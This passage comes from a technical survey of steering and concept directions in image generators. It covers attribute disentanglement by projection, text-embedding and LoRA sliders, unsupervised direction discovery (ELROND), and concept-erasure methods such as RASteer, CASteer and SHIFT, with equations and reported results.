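A diffusion transformer has no default layer to steer. *FluxSpace* (2025), which presents an editing method for flow-based models, calls the lack of a fixed-size, GAN-like latent space a significant challenge. Wang and colleagues applied NA-RFM to SiT-XL/2, a diffusion transformer with 28 blocks, steering two or three blocks between the 12th and the 20th and choosing a different set for most classes. Average accuracy on the four ImageNet classes was 61.3%, compared with 12.9% for noise alignment alone and 75.8% for the full method on the U-Net. Image quality was also worse than the U-Net's,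 with an FID of 152 against 98. Directions learned from examples can therefore steer a transformer, but Wang and colleagues leave choosing the blocks systematically to future work.

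## Separating an attribute from the attributes that occur with it

A difference of means includes everything that differs on average between its two groups, so it can entangle one attribute with others. For example, a glasses direction also includes age if the people wearing glasses are older on average. The usual fix is to project an age direction out of the glasses direction, which removes much of the entanglement in some latent spaces but almost none in others.

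### How a second attribute gets in

Suppose that glasses and age each add their own shift to an activation:

$$h = b + g\,u_g + y\,u_y + \text{noise}.$$

Here $g$ is 1 for a face with glasses and 0 for one without, $y$ is the person's age in years, and $u_g$ and $u_y$ are the shifts for glasses and for one year of age. Subtracting the average without glasses from the average with glasses gives

$$v = u_g + (\bar y_1 - \bar y_0)\,u_y,$$

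where $\bar y_1$ and $\bar y_0$ are the average ages of the two groups. If these are 50 and 38, adding $v$ adds glasses and twelve years. Collecting more pictures from the same source averages out the noise but leaves the twelve years in place. They disappear only if the two groups have the same average age.

### Removing it by projection

Let $v_0$ be the direction to repair and $a$ the unwanted one. We subtract a multiple $c$ of $a$ so that nothing is left along $a$:

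$$(v_0 - c\,a)\cdot a = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = \frac{v_0\cdot a}{\|a\|^2}.$$

If $v_0 = (2,1)$ and $a = (1,2)$, then $c = 4/5$, and subtracting $ca = (0.8, 1.6)$ from $v_0$ leaves $v = (1.2, -0.6)$. The dot product of $v$ and $a$ is zero, but $v$ is only 60% as long as $v_0$. In general, $v$ is $\sqrt{1-\cos^2\theta}$ times as long as $v_0$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $v_0$ and $a$, so the more the two directions overlap, the weaker the edit is at a given steering strength.

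For several unwanted directions, put them in the columns of a matrix $V$ and subtract a combination $Vc$. Requiring $V^\top(v_0 - Vc) = 0$ gives $c = (V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top v_0$, and therefore the same projection that Chuang and colleagues applied to CLIP's captions:

$$v = \left[I - V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top\right]v_0.$$

Subtracting the original directions one at a time doesn't work unless they are perpendicular to each other. For example, removing $(1,0,0)$ from $(1,1,1)$ leaves $(0,1,1)$. Removing $(1,1,0)$ from that leaves $(-0.5, 0.5, 1)$, which has a component along $(1,0,0)$ again, now negative. The matrix formula gives $(0,0,1)$.

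The repair's accuracy depends on how well the unwanted direction isolates its attribute. If the first coordinate in the two-dimensional example is purely glasses and the second purely age, then both directions mix the two attributes, as they would if both came from the same skewed photographs. The repaired direction $(1.2, -0.6)$ therefore adds glasses but also makes the face younger. Removing the pure age direction $(0,1)$ would have left $(2,0)$, which changes only glasses.

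Recent flow-based editors apply the same projection to velocities during image generation. *h-Flow* (2026) removes the part of the edit parallel to the velocity that reconstructs the source image. *FlowDC* (2025) splits a complicated prompt into separate edits and makes each perpendicular to the ones before it. The order of the edits matters because the first keeps everything it shares with the others.

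### Conditional manipulation in InterFaceGAN

Shen and colleagues call this projection conditional manipulation because it changes one attribute while holding another fixed. InterFaceGAN's directions have length 1, so the formula simplifies to $n_1 - (n_1^\top n_2)\,n_2$.

The overlap between two attributes in Progressive GAN was measured both by the cosine similarity of their directions and by the correlation of their scores over 500,000 generated faces.

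| Pair | Cosine of directions | Correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Age and glasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Gender and glasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |

The pose and smile directions were nearly perpendicular to all the others. The two columns should agree, because under InterFaceGAN's assumptions the correlation between two attributes' scores equals the cosine of the angle between their directions.

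At these angles, using the matrix formula to project both age and gender out of the glasses direction still leaves 84% of its length. In the example pictures, the original direction changed age and gender along with the glasses, while the projected direction added only glasses. Shen and colleagues did not measure how often this worked.

Projection also separated age from glasses in StyleGAN's input space, but it failed in the intermediate space W. The age direction in W was almost perpendicular to the glasses direction, so projection had almost nothing to subtract, yet moving along the age direction still added glasses.

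### Haas and colleagues' measurements in h-space

Haas and colleagues tested projection on five attributes in a diffusion model. They edited 100 random faces along each attribute's original direction and along its projected one, and repeated this ten times with different random seeds. CLIP scored each face by comparing it with a pair of captions, such as "A person wearing glasses" and "A person". Each table cell gives the change in score with the original direction, then with the projected one.

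| Direction added | Smile | Glasses | Age | Gender | Hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.26 → 0.24 | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.08 → 0.04 | 0.31 → 0.09 | 0.07 → 0.03 |
| Glasses | 0.48 → 0.22 | 0.32 → 0.38 | 0.68 → 0.13 | 0.66 → 0.07 | 0.14 → 0.36 |
| Age | 0.07 → 0.02 | 0.40 → 0.38 | 0.74 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.16 | 0.18 → 0.04 |
| Gender | 0.40 → 0.20 | 0.28 → 0.01 | 0.58 → 0.08 | 0.66 → 0.39 | 0.09 → 0.07 |
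| Hat | 0.42 → 0.13 | 0.39 → 0.03 | 0.37 → 0.02 | 0.66 → 0.02 | 0.41 → 0.44 |

The original glasses direction changed the age score by 0.68 and the glasses score by only 0.32. Projection reduced the effect on age to 0.13 and slightly raised the effect on glasses. Across the table, the average side effect fell from 0.36 to 0.12, while the average effect on the intended attribute fell from 0.48 to 0.41. If projection had simply weakened the edits, both averages would have fallen by the same proportion, so it largely separated the attributes.

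Two side effects remained after projection. The age direction still changed the glasses score by 0.38, almost as much as before, and the glasses direction's effect on hats rose from 0.14 to 0.36. The effect on hats may have risen because the original glasses direction contained parts with opposite effects on hats, which partly cancelled until projection removed one of them. A zero dot product with another attribute's direction did not guarantee a zero effect on that attribute.

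Some of the numbers may reflect CLIP's scoring more than changes in the pictures. Four different original directions changed the gender score by the same 0.66, which looks like a ceiling, since the score can't change any further once an edit turns nearly every face into one gender. The smile direction raised the glasses score more than the smile score. It may have added glasses, but "A person" also describes someone in glasses, and CLIP may associate certain faces with glasses that aren't there. Every entry is positive, so the table may give the size of each change without its sign. A direction that overcorrected and made faces slightly younger would then look the same as one that still aged them slightly.

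CLIP is at least independent of the attribute classifier that chose the examples. Human ratings of a sample of the edits would have settled most of these doubts.

### Why perpendicular directions can still interfere

For activations with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the covariance between readings along $w$ and $c$ is $w^\top\Sigma c$. This is zero for every pair of perpendicular directions only if the variance is the same in every direction, as in a GAN's input space. For example, if two coordinates have a correlation of 0.8, readings along the perpendicular directions $w = (1,0)$ and $c = (0,1)$ also have a correlation of 0.8.

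Two readings can be uncorrelated and still be dependent. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) proves that, in general, whether two directions are perpendicular does not determine whether their readings are independent. Its counterexample is a vector drawn uniformly from the surface of a sphere, where CLIP's vectors lie. If one coordinate of a unit vector is 0.9, no other coordinate can exceed 0.44, so knowing the first limits the possible values of the rest.

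Separating attributes is also difficult because more than one steering direction can produce the same change. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) compared its vectors for "smile" and "anime" with those of SAEdit, a method that finds directions with a separately trained network. Both sets worked, but the two vectors for each edit had a cosine similarity close to zero. Projecting out one glasses direction can therefore leave another in place, which may be what happened in W.

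*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) shows that if changing one concept never alters a linear classifier's output for another, the shift for the first must be perpendicular to the classifier's weight vector for the second. To remove age from another attribute's direction, the vector to project out is therefore the classifier's weight vector for age. The difference of means between old and young faces may be a poor estimate of that vector.

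### Attributes that belong together

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, adjust all the directions at once instead of repairing one and leaving the others alone. They minimise

$$L = L_{\text{fit}} + \lambda\,\|CC^\top - I\|^2,$$

where the rows of $C$ are the concept directions at length 1 and $L_{\text{fit}}$ measures how well each direction fits its own labels. The second term is zero when all the directions are perpendicular. If $\lambda$ is too large, the directions become perpendicular but stop matching their concepts.

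On the 40 attributes of CelebA, the directions became almost perfectly perpendicular with little average loss in how well they separated positive from negative examples. The effect varied by attribute, though. In one image classifier, separation improved most for "pale skin" and worsened most for "young". Age may be hard to isolate because it consists partly of other attributes on the list, such as grey hair.

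In their controlled test, separating the attributes was the right choice. They printed a timestamp on 40% of the blond portraits and 0.5% of the others, so that a classifier would learn to use it as a clue to blond hair. They also put a white box on half of the pictures with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. Projecting the ordinary timestamp direction out of the classifier's activations noticeably lowered its accuracy on clean pictures. Projecting out the adjusted direction instead made the classifier robust to timestamps and kept its accuracy on clean pictures high. In an image generator, adding the ordinary "necktie" direction produced moustaches and glasses as well as a tie, while the adjusted direction added mainly the tie.

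A timestamp and a white box are unrelated, and the two occurred together only because the researchers put them there. "Smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open" also had very similar directions, but because a smile raises the cheeks and often opens the mouth. Projecting the other two attributes out of the smile direction would remove much of the smile. A useful test is whether the edited picture would still make sense. Young people do wear glasses, but a broad smile can hardly leave the cheeks and mouth unchanged. Erogullari and colleagues allow for such cases by giving each pair of concepts its own weight, which a person has to choose.

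### Making cleaner pairs

The alternative is to keep the second attribute out of the contrast from the start. Zeng and colleagues do this with edited image pairs, which put the same people and scenes in both groups. The user still has to decide what belongs to the concept. Zeng and colleagues' instruction for "old" asks for wrinkles, age spots and grey or white thinning hair, so the direction deliberately includes grey hair.

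If an editing model consistently makes an unintended change, such as adding glasses whenever it ages a face, the direction computed from its edited pairs would include that change. Some contrasts also can't be made by editing. When Zeng and colleagues tried to turn outside views into a participant's own view, only one pair in twelve was usable.

Even pairs that differ only in the target attribute can't remove an association that the steered model has learned. Zeng and colleagues computed a direction from English sentences and their French translations, which have the same meaning. Adding it during image generation made the scenes look more French and the people more feminine. Applying projection to the direction computed from the pairs could still help in such cases.

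When clean pairs are unavailable, a method can compare several sets of examples that have different accidental correlations. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) does this for language models. It learns one direction that all the sets share and a perpendicular remainder for each set. In a hard test that reversed the correlation, all variants of the method exceeded 99% accuracy, while the best single direction reached 95.8%.

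### RASteer

Entanglement does more damage when the aim is to remove a concept from an image generator. Existing steering methods subtract the concept's direction from any activation that aligns with it, and other concepts may share part of that direction. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *RASteer* that erasing the video-game character Sonic this way made the generator draw Snoopy as an ordinary dog.

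RASteer takes a list of concepts to keep and computes a direction for each from pairs of prompts with and without it. Let $f$ be the direction to erase, at length 1, and let the columns of $U$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions to keep. The overlap is $o = \|U^\top f\|^2$, which is 0 if $f$ shares nothing with the kept concepts and 1 if it lies entirely among them. RASteer then steers along

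$$d \propto f - (1-o)\,UU^\top f.$$

Replacing the factor $1-o$ with 1 would give the full projection. Suppose $f = (0.8, 0.6)$ and the only kept concept lies along $(0,1)$. The overlap is 0.36, so RASteer removes 64% of the second coordinate and gets $(0.97, 0.26)$ after rescaling. Full projection gives $(1,0)$, which is further from the original direction. The overlap depends on the layer and the denoising step, so the amount removed does too.

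Some of the shared part is kept because it may also belong to the target. For example, Snoopy and Mickey Mouse are both cartoon characters, and a direction that excludes everything they share may not be enough to erase Snoopy. The table gives the percentage of Stable Diffusion 1.4 pictures that CLIP still recognised as the target, so lower is better.

| Direction used | Erasing Snoopy | Erasing Van Gogh's style |
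|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 98.3 | 99.6 |
| Original direction | 25.4 | 51.7 |
| Full projection | 12.1 | 11.2 |
| RASteer | 10.8 | 32.9 |

Both forms of projection erased the target better than the original direction did, so the shared part was hindering erasure as well as harming other concepts. RASteer also did about half as much damage to Mickey when erasing Snoopy, with an FID from the unedited pictures of 82 instead of 171. Full projection protected the kept concepts even better.

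The results for Van Gogh are mixed. Full projection seems far better in the Van Gogh column, where CLIP identified the artist less often. But the pictures made with full projection also had a higher CLIP similarity to the target and a lower FID from the unedited Van Gogh pictures, so more of the style apparently remained. The case for partial projection is therefore clearer for Snoopy than for Van Gogh.

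The list of things to keep can be short and ordinary. To erase nudity, Wu and colleagues kept only person, dog, car, pizza, train and bench. On a standard set of prompts that tend to produce unsafe pictures, a detector found 13 exposed body parts with RASteer, 24 with CASteer, the steering method it modifies, and 612 without erasure. RASteer also changed pictures from ordinary captions less than CASteer did (an LPIPS of 0.304 instead of 0.351), although most of those captions describe things not on the list.

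## Directions in the text conditioning of image generators

A text-to-image model converts its prompt into vectors before generating an image. Researchers can add a concept direction to those vectors without changing the image network. The contrastive examples for finding the direction can be sentences, as with CLIP's caption contrasts.

### From prompt to picture

The text encoder splits the prompt into tokens and computes one vector for each, called a token embedding. In Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), each token embedding has 2,048 numbers, formed by joining the outputs of two CLIP text encoders. The image network receives all the token embeddings at every denoising step. In its cross-attention layers, each position in the picture receives a weighted mix of information from the tokens, so the area that becomes a woman's face draws heavily on "woman". The encoder runs once per prompt, so adding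 a vector to its output affects every denoising step.

CLIP's caption contrasts use one vector for the whole caption. Token embeddings keep the words apart, which makes it possible to edit one object.

CLIP's text encoder is causal, so a token's embedding depends only on that token and the ones before it. The embedding of "person" therefore carries information about "old" in "an old person", but none about the sunglasses in "a person wearing sunglasses".

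### Ageing one person in a picture

Baumann, Krause and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous, Subject-Specific Attribute Control in T2I Models by Identifying Semantic Directions*, take the contrast at the noun. They encode a neutral prompt $P_i$, such as "a photo of a person", and a prompt $P_i^+$ with an adjective added, such as "a photo of an old person". The direction is the average difference between the two embeddings of the noun $S$:

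$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(E(P_i^+) - E(P_i)\right)_{[S]}.$$

To age only the man in "a photo of a man and a woman sitting on a bench", they add $\alpha v$ to the embedding of "man" and leave the other tokens unchanged.

Moving along a direction in the text embeddings works only near the original prompt. Baumann and colleagues moved gradually from the embeddings for a portrait of a car to those for a portrait of a frog, and the picture changed abruptly over a short stretch. It changed smoothly when they moved from a car to an SUV.

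The plain difference also had side effects. A direction for expensive vehicles sometimes turned the car to face the other way. Baumann and colleagues therefore developed a second method that uses the image network to learn the direction:

1. Generate a picture from the neutral prompt and add random noise $\epsilon$ to it.
2. Run the image network on the noisy picture $x_t$ with the "old" prompt and again with the "young" one. Call the difference between the two noise predictions $\Delta\epsilon$.
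3. Adjust $v$ so that adding $\alpha v$ to the noun changes the prediction by about $\alpha\Delta\epsilon$. The training loss is

$$\left\|(\epsilon + \alpha\Delta\epsilon) - \hat\epsilon(x_t,\, e + \alpha v)\right\|^2,$$

where $\hat\epsilon$ is the network's prediction, $e$ is the prompt's embeddings, and $v$ is added only at the noun. Training repeats this for many pictures, noise levels and values of $\alpha$ between −5 and 5. It runs for 1,000 steps, although most directions settle within about ten. The learned method can also handle "wearing sunglasses", because its contrast comes from the image network's predictions and not from the noun's embedding.

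Directions learned on "man", "woman" and "person" also worked on "doctor", "firefighter" and "Jane". Colours were harder to confine to one object, and making one chair red could turn other objects red too if the strength was high.

### Concept Sliders

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, fit almost the same contrast, but store the result in the weights of the image network. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which replaces a layer's weight matrix $W_0$ with

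$$W = W_0 + \alpha BA.$$

$B$ is tall and narrow, and $A$ is short and wide. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, $W_0$ has a million entries, but $B$ and $A$ together have only 8,000 if the rank (the number of columns in $B$) is 4. Training changes only $B$ and $A$. Afterwards, the user moves the slider by changing $\alpha$.

The adapted network learns to match this target, computed with the original network:

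$$\epsilon(x_t, c) + \eta\sum_{p}\left[\epsilon(x_t, (c_+, p)) - \epsilon(x_t, (c_-, p))\right].$$

For age, $c$ is "person", $c_+$ is "old person" and $c_-$ is "young person". The scale $\eta$ sets the size of the shift. The terms $p$ name attributes that should stay the same, such as race, and appear on both sides of the contrast so that they largely cancel.

On SDXL, the age slider raised the CLIP score for the edited description by 3.93 points, with an LPIPS (a measure of how much the picture changed) of 0.06. Prompt-to-Prompt, which changes the prompt but reuses the original picture's attention patterns, raised the score by 1.10 points with an LPIPS of 0.15. For rust, the two methods raised the score by about the same amount (7.60 and 7.67 points), but the slider changed the picture much less (an LPIPS of 0.09 against 0.25).

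Sliders can also be trained on pairs of pictures, which helps with changes that are hard to describe. The adaptor learns to reconstruct the "before" pictures at negative strength and the "after" pictures at positive strength. A slider trained on pairs with smaller and larger eyes increased eye area by 175%, close to the 184% increase in the training pairs. Gandikota and colleagues also copied the effects of individual StyleGAN channels into sliders, and combined more than 50 sliders without losing picture quality.

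### Cost, precision and side effects

Baumann and colleagues compared the methods on SDXL by changing people's ages. For prompts with two people, they divided the change in the target person's CLIP score by the change in the other person's, so a higher ratio means a more selective edit. They also divided identity change and LPIPS by the size of the age change so that weak edits would not have an advantage.

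| Method | Target ÷ other person | Identity change | LPIPS | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective in the prompt | 4.14 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 12.0 |
| Plain difference | 2.38 | 1.20 | 0.58 | 12.0 |
| Learned direction, all steps | 3.47 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 12.0 |
| Learned direction, after 20% of steps | 3.35 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 12.0 |
| Concept Slider | none | 0.45 | 0.20 | 33.8 |

A Concept Slider ages everyone in the picture, so it has no ratio of the target's change to the other person's. The learned direction is selective, but the other person's score still changes by about 30% as much as the target's. Combining this direction with AdapEdit, which keeps the rest of the picture stable, raised the ratio to 6.46, though on the older Stable Diffusion 1.5.

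The learned direction also had fewer side effects than the slider. Much of this advantage depends on leaving the early steps unedited, since LPIPS more than doubles when editing starts at the first step. The slider's longer running time may be avoidable, because the product $BA$ can be merged into the original weights without adding computation.

The plain difference takes the least preparation but had by far the worst side effects. But in an earlier version of the paper, plain directions did about as well as learned ones when adding an attribute, and did worse mainly when reducing it.

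### Later work on sliders

Several later methods make sliders for image editors that follow written instructions. SliderEdit trains adaptors that control each part of an instruction separately, and Kontinuous Kontext gives the editor an extra input for edit strength. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) trains a small adaptor for one task, switching a scene's lights on or off. It runs the adaptor at equal positive and negative strengths to extract a direction in the model's velocity, and the sign determines which way the lights switch.

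*FreeSliders* (2025) offers training-free sliders for images, audio and video. Concept Sliders remain a standard baseline, for example in *CASL*, which trains them for 1,000 iterations at rank 4.

### Choosing the range of strengths

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, by Yiğit Ekin and Yossi Gandelsman, returns to the plain difference of means. A language model writes 100 balanced prompts for each concept, so that age, for example, does not vary with gender. Ekin and Gandelsman average the embeddings of only the tokens that express the attribute, such as "young" and "old", and scale the difference between the means to length 1.

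A language model also chooses which tokens to add the vector to. To make someone smile, it picks "man" in the prompt "a man" but "sad" in "a sad man". Steering every token gave slightly stronger edits than steering only the chosen ones, but moved the picture much further from the original (a perceptual distance of 0.34 instead of 0.20). Steering only the first token had little effect.

The useful strengths differ between concepts and prompts, so Ekin and Gandelsman search for them automatically:

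1. Project the embeddings of the positive prompts onto the direction, and take the largest value as the first estimate of the maximum strength.
2. Generate a picture at twice that strength. If it is still close enough to the original, double the maximum and try again. Three doublings were always enough.
3. Spread several strengths evenly between zero and the maximum, generate a picture at each, and measure the perceptual distance between neighbours.
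4. Add a new strength in the middle of any gap that is too large, and shift the others until the visible changes are about equal.
5. Discard strengths at which the picture has barely changed or has changed too much.

The method needs no training, but the first edit of a new prompt is much slower than an ordinary generation, which takes 3 seconds. For each prompt, the search generates about 14 pictures and takes 26 seconds. Writing the contrastive prompts takes another 68 seconds, but only once per concept.

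Ekin and Gandelsman measured edit success by the increase in a vision-language model's score for whether the picture shows the requested change. Their measure of smoothness, called MID, splits the slider into five steps and compares two sets of proportions:

$$\text{MID} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{5}|p_i - q_i|,$$

where $p_i$ is step $i$'s share of the total change in the attribute score, and $q_i$ is its share of the total visible change. If the attribute changes evenly but 60% of the visible change comes in the first step and 10% in each of the others, MID is 0.4. Lower is better.

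| Method | Generator | Trained | Edit success | MID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text vector | FLUX.1 | No | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Concept Slider | FLUX.1 | Yes | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| SAEdit | FLUX.1 | Yes | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| FluxSpace | FLUX.1 | No | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Text vector | Qwen-Image-Edit | No | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| SliderEdit | FLUX.1 Kontext | Yes | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Kontinuous Kontext | FLUX.1 Kontext | Yes | 0.48 | 0.45 |

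On FLUX.1, the text vector did about as well as a trained Concept Slider. The last three rows are harder to compare because they use different generators. MID is also an imperfect measure of smoothness. A slider that made the whole change in one jump would get a perfect score of 0, since the attribute and the picture would change at the same step.

The plain difference performs much better in these results than in those of Baumann and colleagues. Ekin and Gandelsman chose the tokens and strengths more carefully, but they also used newer generators. FLUX.1's main text encoder, T5, isn't causal, so any token's embedding can carry information from the whole prompt. The experiments don't show which of these factors matters most.

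### Directions that nobody named

All these methods need someone to name the attribute first. Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *ELROND*, instead look for variation among pictures generated from a single prompt. They generate 10,000 pictures of, say, "a picture of a cat" and repeatedly pick two of them. They add noise to one picture, let the model predict the clean version, and compute how the embedding of "cat" would have to change to bring the prediction closer to the other picture. With $f$ for the prediction, $z_j$ for the other picture and $J$ for the matrix of derivatives of $f$ with respect to the token embedding, the gradient is

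$$g = 2J^\top(f - z_j).$$

Moving the embedding against $g$ brings the prediction closer to $z_j$. Multiplying by $J^\top$ removes any differences between the pictures that the token can't affect. Skierś and colleagues collect 10,000 gradients and break them down into directions with either PCA or a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each gradient from a few learned directions.

ELROND was tested on a small model trained to draw shapes with a known number of varying attributes, from three for squares to six for circles. The directions it recovered covered 94% to 97% of the true space of variation. For circles, it found eight dimensions instead of six. The two extra ones changed the picture six to nine times as much as random directions did, so they probably reflect a quirk of the trained model rather than an error in the search.

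ELROND's directions can't be checked against a known answer in large models, so Skierś and colleagues measured how much moving along them changed the pictures. Moving the "cat" embedding along these directions changed the picture by an average perceptual distance of 0.230, compared with 0.068 for random directions of the same length.

They also compared ELROND with SliderSpace, a successor to Concept Sliders that finds its directions by running PCA on the CLIP vectors of generated pictures. With equal computing time, ELROND produced more varied pictures for four of five concepts, but they matched the prompt slightly less well. Skierś and colleagues argue that CLIP organises visual variation differently from the image generator. As evidence, they moved in a straight line between pairs of prompts and found that consecutive steps in CLIP's image space had an average cosine similarity of −0.47.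 But steps between points scattered at random around one spot would give about −0.5, so this figure may reflect jitter between pictures more than a curved path.

ELROND can restore variety to models that have lost it. SDXL-DMD, a version of SDXL trained to generate images in fewer steps, tends to draw similar people. Adding random combinations of three directions brought its pictures of people closer to SDXL's, reducing the FID between them from 86.9 to 38.9.

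PCA gives 65 to 95 directions per concept, the autoencoder gives well over a thousand, and each direction still needs a name. Some directions have no visible effect or only add strange textures, and strong edits to one subject can spread to others.

### Text encoder or image network?

In SCALEX, Zeng and colleagues object that directions in text embeddings mainly reflect associations in language and show little about the image model's internal structure. The objection is strongest for the plain difference between prompt embeddings, because computing it doesn't involve the image network. For example, Ekin and Gandelsman prompted a generator for a five-fingered hand and for a six-fingered one, and got five fingers both times. Adding the difference between those two prompts' embeddings therefore can't produce a sixth finger.

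Directions also transfer between generators that share a text encoder. Baumann and colleagues learned directions on SDXL that also worked on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and even on aMUSEd, which isn't a diffusion model. This suggests that the directions depend largely on the encoder. But each generator has learned to turn the same embeddings into pictures, so they could respond similarly even if they represent a concept such as age differently internally.

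The objection is weaker for ELROND and for learned directions, because both use gradients from the image network. SDXL and SDXL-DMD have the same text encoders, yet directions found in SDXL restored variety to SDXL-DMD better than directions found in SDXL-DMD itself (an FID of 33.6 versus 38.9 for people). The image network therefore seems to influence which directions ELROND finds. Still, these methods identify changes in the input that affect the image, and the network could represent the attribute quite differently in its own layers.

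A more direct test would first find an age direction inside the image network, using photographs instead of prompts. Researchers could then add the text vector for "old" while projecting out the internal direction. If faces stopped ageing but other edits still worked, the text vector would be acting through that direction. If faces still aged, it would have to be acting by another route. Adding the internal direction with an empty prompt would test whether the image network can age a face without text. In FLUX, where text and image tokens pass through the same blocks, this last test would have to add the direction only to the image tokens.

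## Steering the attention and transformer layers of image generators

Researchers can also apply the steering method used in language models inside the image network, usually at many layers at once. Most of this work aims to stop a generator from producing certain content, such as nudity, a cartoon character or an artist's style. CASteer does this in generators with cross-attention layers, and SHIFT does it in FLUX, which has none.

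### CASteer

Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues (2025), in *CASteer*, steer the outputs of the cross-attention layers, where information from the prompt enters the picture. Each layer computes one output vector per patch. To erase Snoopy, the method works as follows:

1. Write 50 pairs of prompts such as "junco, with Snoopy" and "junco" (a small bird), and generate both pictures in a pair from the same starting noise.
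2. Record the output of every cross-attention layer at every denoising step, and average it over the patches.
3. Average over the pairs, subtract the average without Snoopy from the average with Snoopy, and scale the result to length 1. This gives one vector $s$ for each layer and step.
4. When generating a new picture, replace each patch's output $c$ at that layer and step with

$$c' = c - \beta\,\max(s\cdot c,\,0)\,s.$$

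The dot product $s\cdot c$ measures how much Snoopy the patch contains, and the higher it is, the more the edit removes. Setting $\beta = 1$ projects the concept out, but Gaintseva and colleagues use $\beta = 2$, which reverses the concept's component. If $s = (1,0)$, the output (3,4) becomes (0,4) at $\beta = 1$ and (−3,4) at $\beta = 2$. They chose 2 because it preserves the vector's length (5 in this example). Patches with a negative dot product are left unchanged, because the reversal would turn (−3,4) into (3,4) and add the concept to a patch that lacked it.

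A heat map of $s\cdot c$ over the patches shows where the subtraction acts. Gaintseva and colleagues drew one for SDXL at a single layer in the first denoising step. In a picture of Snoopy, the values were high on the patches where Snoopy later appeared. In pictures of Pikachu and of a dog, they were low everywhere. The vector is an average over all patches, which dilutes a local concept, but scaling it to length 1 restores its size. The method then computes $s\cdot c$ for each patch separately.

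Subtracting in proportion to the reading was essential. When Gaintseva and colleagues subtracted the same amount from every patch, a CLIP-based score for Snoopy fell only from 78.5 to 72.8, whereas proportional subtraction lowered it to 48.5. Subtracting a fixed amount of a nudity vector raised the FID on ordinary captions from 14 to 55.

The main results are for Stable Diffusion 1.4. I2P is a set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures.

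| Measure | No steering | CASteer |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed body parts detected, I2P | 646 | 7 |
| Inappropriate pictures of any kind, I2P | 48.9% | 25.6% |
| Van Gogh's style recognised by GPT-4o | 95% | 25% |
| Four other artists' styles recognised | 95% | 86% |
| FID on ordinary captions, nudity vector | 14.04 | 13.02 |
| CLIP score on ordinary captions, nudity vector | 31.34 | 31.09 |

The nudity vector removed almost all the detections and barely affected ordinary pictures, though RASteer's comparison found a slightly smaller reduction. The method did much less well in the second row, where it used an average of the vectors for hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, shocking, sexual and illegal content, and about half of the inappropriate pictures remained. A single averaged vector may not suit any of the seven categories well.

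Erasing one character also changed similar ones. People found Snoopy in 3.3% of CASteer's pictures, compared with 44.4% for SPM, a method that trains a small adaptor. But erasing Snoopy with CASteer changed pictures of Mickey Mouse much more (an FID from the originals of 90, against 22 for SPM). DoCo, which trains the generator to forget a concept, lowered the Snoopy score about as far as CASteer did, with an FID for Mickey of 31. On nudity, however, DoCo left more detections than the original model had. CASteer therefore has the advantage of handling both kinds of concept without training, but it is not the most precise method for cartoon characters.

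The vectors also contain more than the intended concept. Gaintseva and colleagues replaced all of the cross-attention outputs with the vectors for "hat", so that the generator received no other information from a prompt. It drew girls wearing hats. The prompt pairs had the form "a girl with a hat" and "a girl", and the subtraction evidently did not cancel the girl completely.

Which layers to steer depends on the concept. Steering any single cross-attention layer of SDXL had almost no effect. Steering only the last 36 was enough to remove Van Gogh's style, and it changed other artists' pictures less than steering every layer did. But for Snoopy, steering these layers lowered the score only from 74.3 to 57.2, while steering all layers lowered it to 48.7. Gaintseva and colleagues suggest that steering late layers is enough for textures but not for objects.

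The vectors for SDXL came from SDXL-Turbo, a distilled version trained to generate an image in very few steps. A single step of SDXL-Turbo gave one vector per layer, and these vectors were used at all 30 steps of the full model. Computing the vectors for an object took about seven minutes.

### SHIFT

FLUX lacks the separate cross-attention layers that CASteer usually steers. Instead, its text and image tokens attend to each other in the same operation. *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) steers the text tokens in FLUX's 19 double-stream blocks, which keep text and image activations separate.

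A block takes in an activation $X$, computes an update $R$ and outputs $X + R$. Konovalova and colleagues considered steering either the update or the output. Write $X^+$ and $R^+$ for a prompt with the concept, and $X^-$ and $R^-$ for the same prompt without it. Suppose the aim is to turn the second into the first. Adding the difference between the updates gives

$$X^- + R^- + (R^+ - R^-) = X^- + R^+.$$

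The target is $X^+ + R^+$, so the result is still wrong by $X^+ - X^-$, the difference that was already there when the activation entered the block. Adding the difference between the outputs instead gives

$$(X^- + R^-) + \left[(X^+ + R^+) - (X^- + R^-)\right] = X^+ + R^+,$$

which is exactly the target. Erasing a concept works the same way with the signs reversed.

The result is exact for one pair and one block, but SHIFT uses an average over many pairs and steers all 19 blocks. If steering the first block already produced the right activation, the second block would receive the right input, and adding the full difference again would overshoot. The derivation therefore supports steering the output but does not determine how strongly to steer.

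Konovalova and colleagues found that steering the output worked slightly better than steering the text part of the attention result, which contributes to the update. On nudity, output steering left 85 detections with an FID of 32.3, while attention steering left 97 with an FID of 34.5. The two methods erased Snoopy equally well, but output steering changed pictures of dogs less (an FID from the originals of 37 instead of 56).

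SHIFT needs 20 pairs of prompts for an object or style and 135 for nudity. The nudity pairs combine 15 descriptions of people with 9 contexts, as in "a girl on a beach, nudity" and "a girl on a beach". From these pairs it computes a difference of means for every text position in every block, and scales each to length 1. The steering strength for a block is

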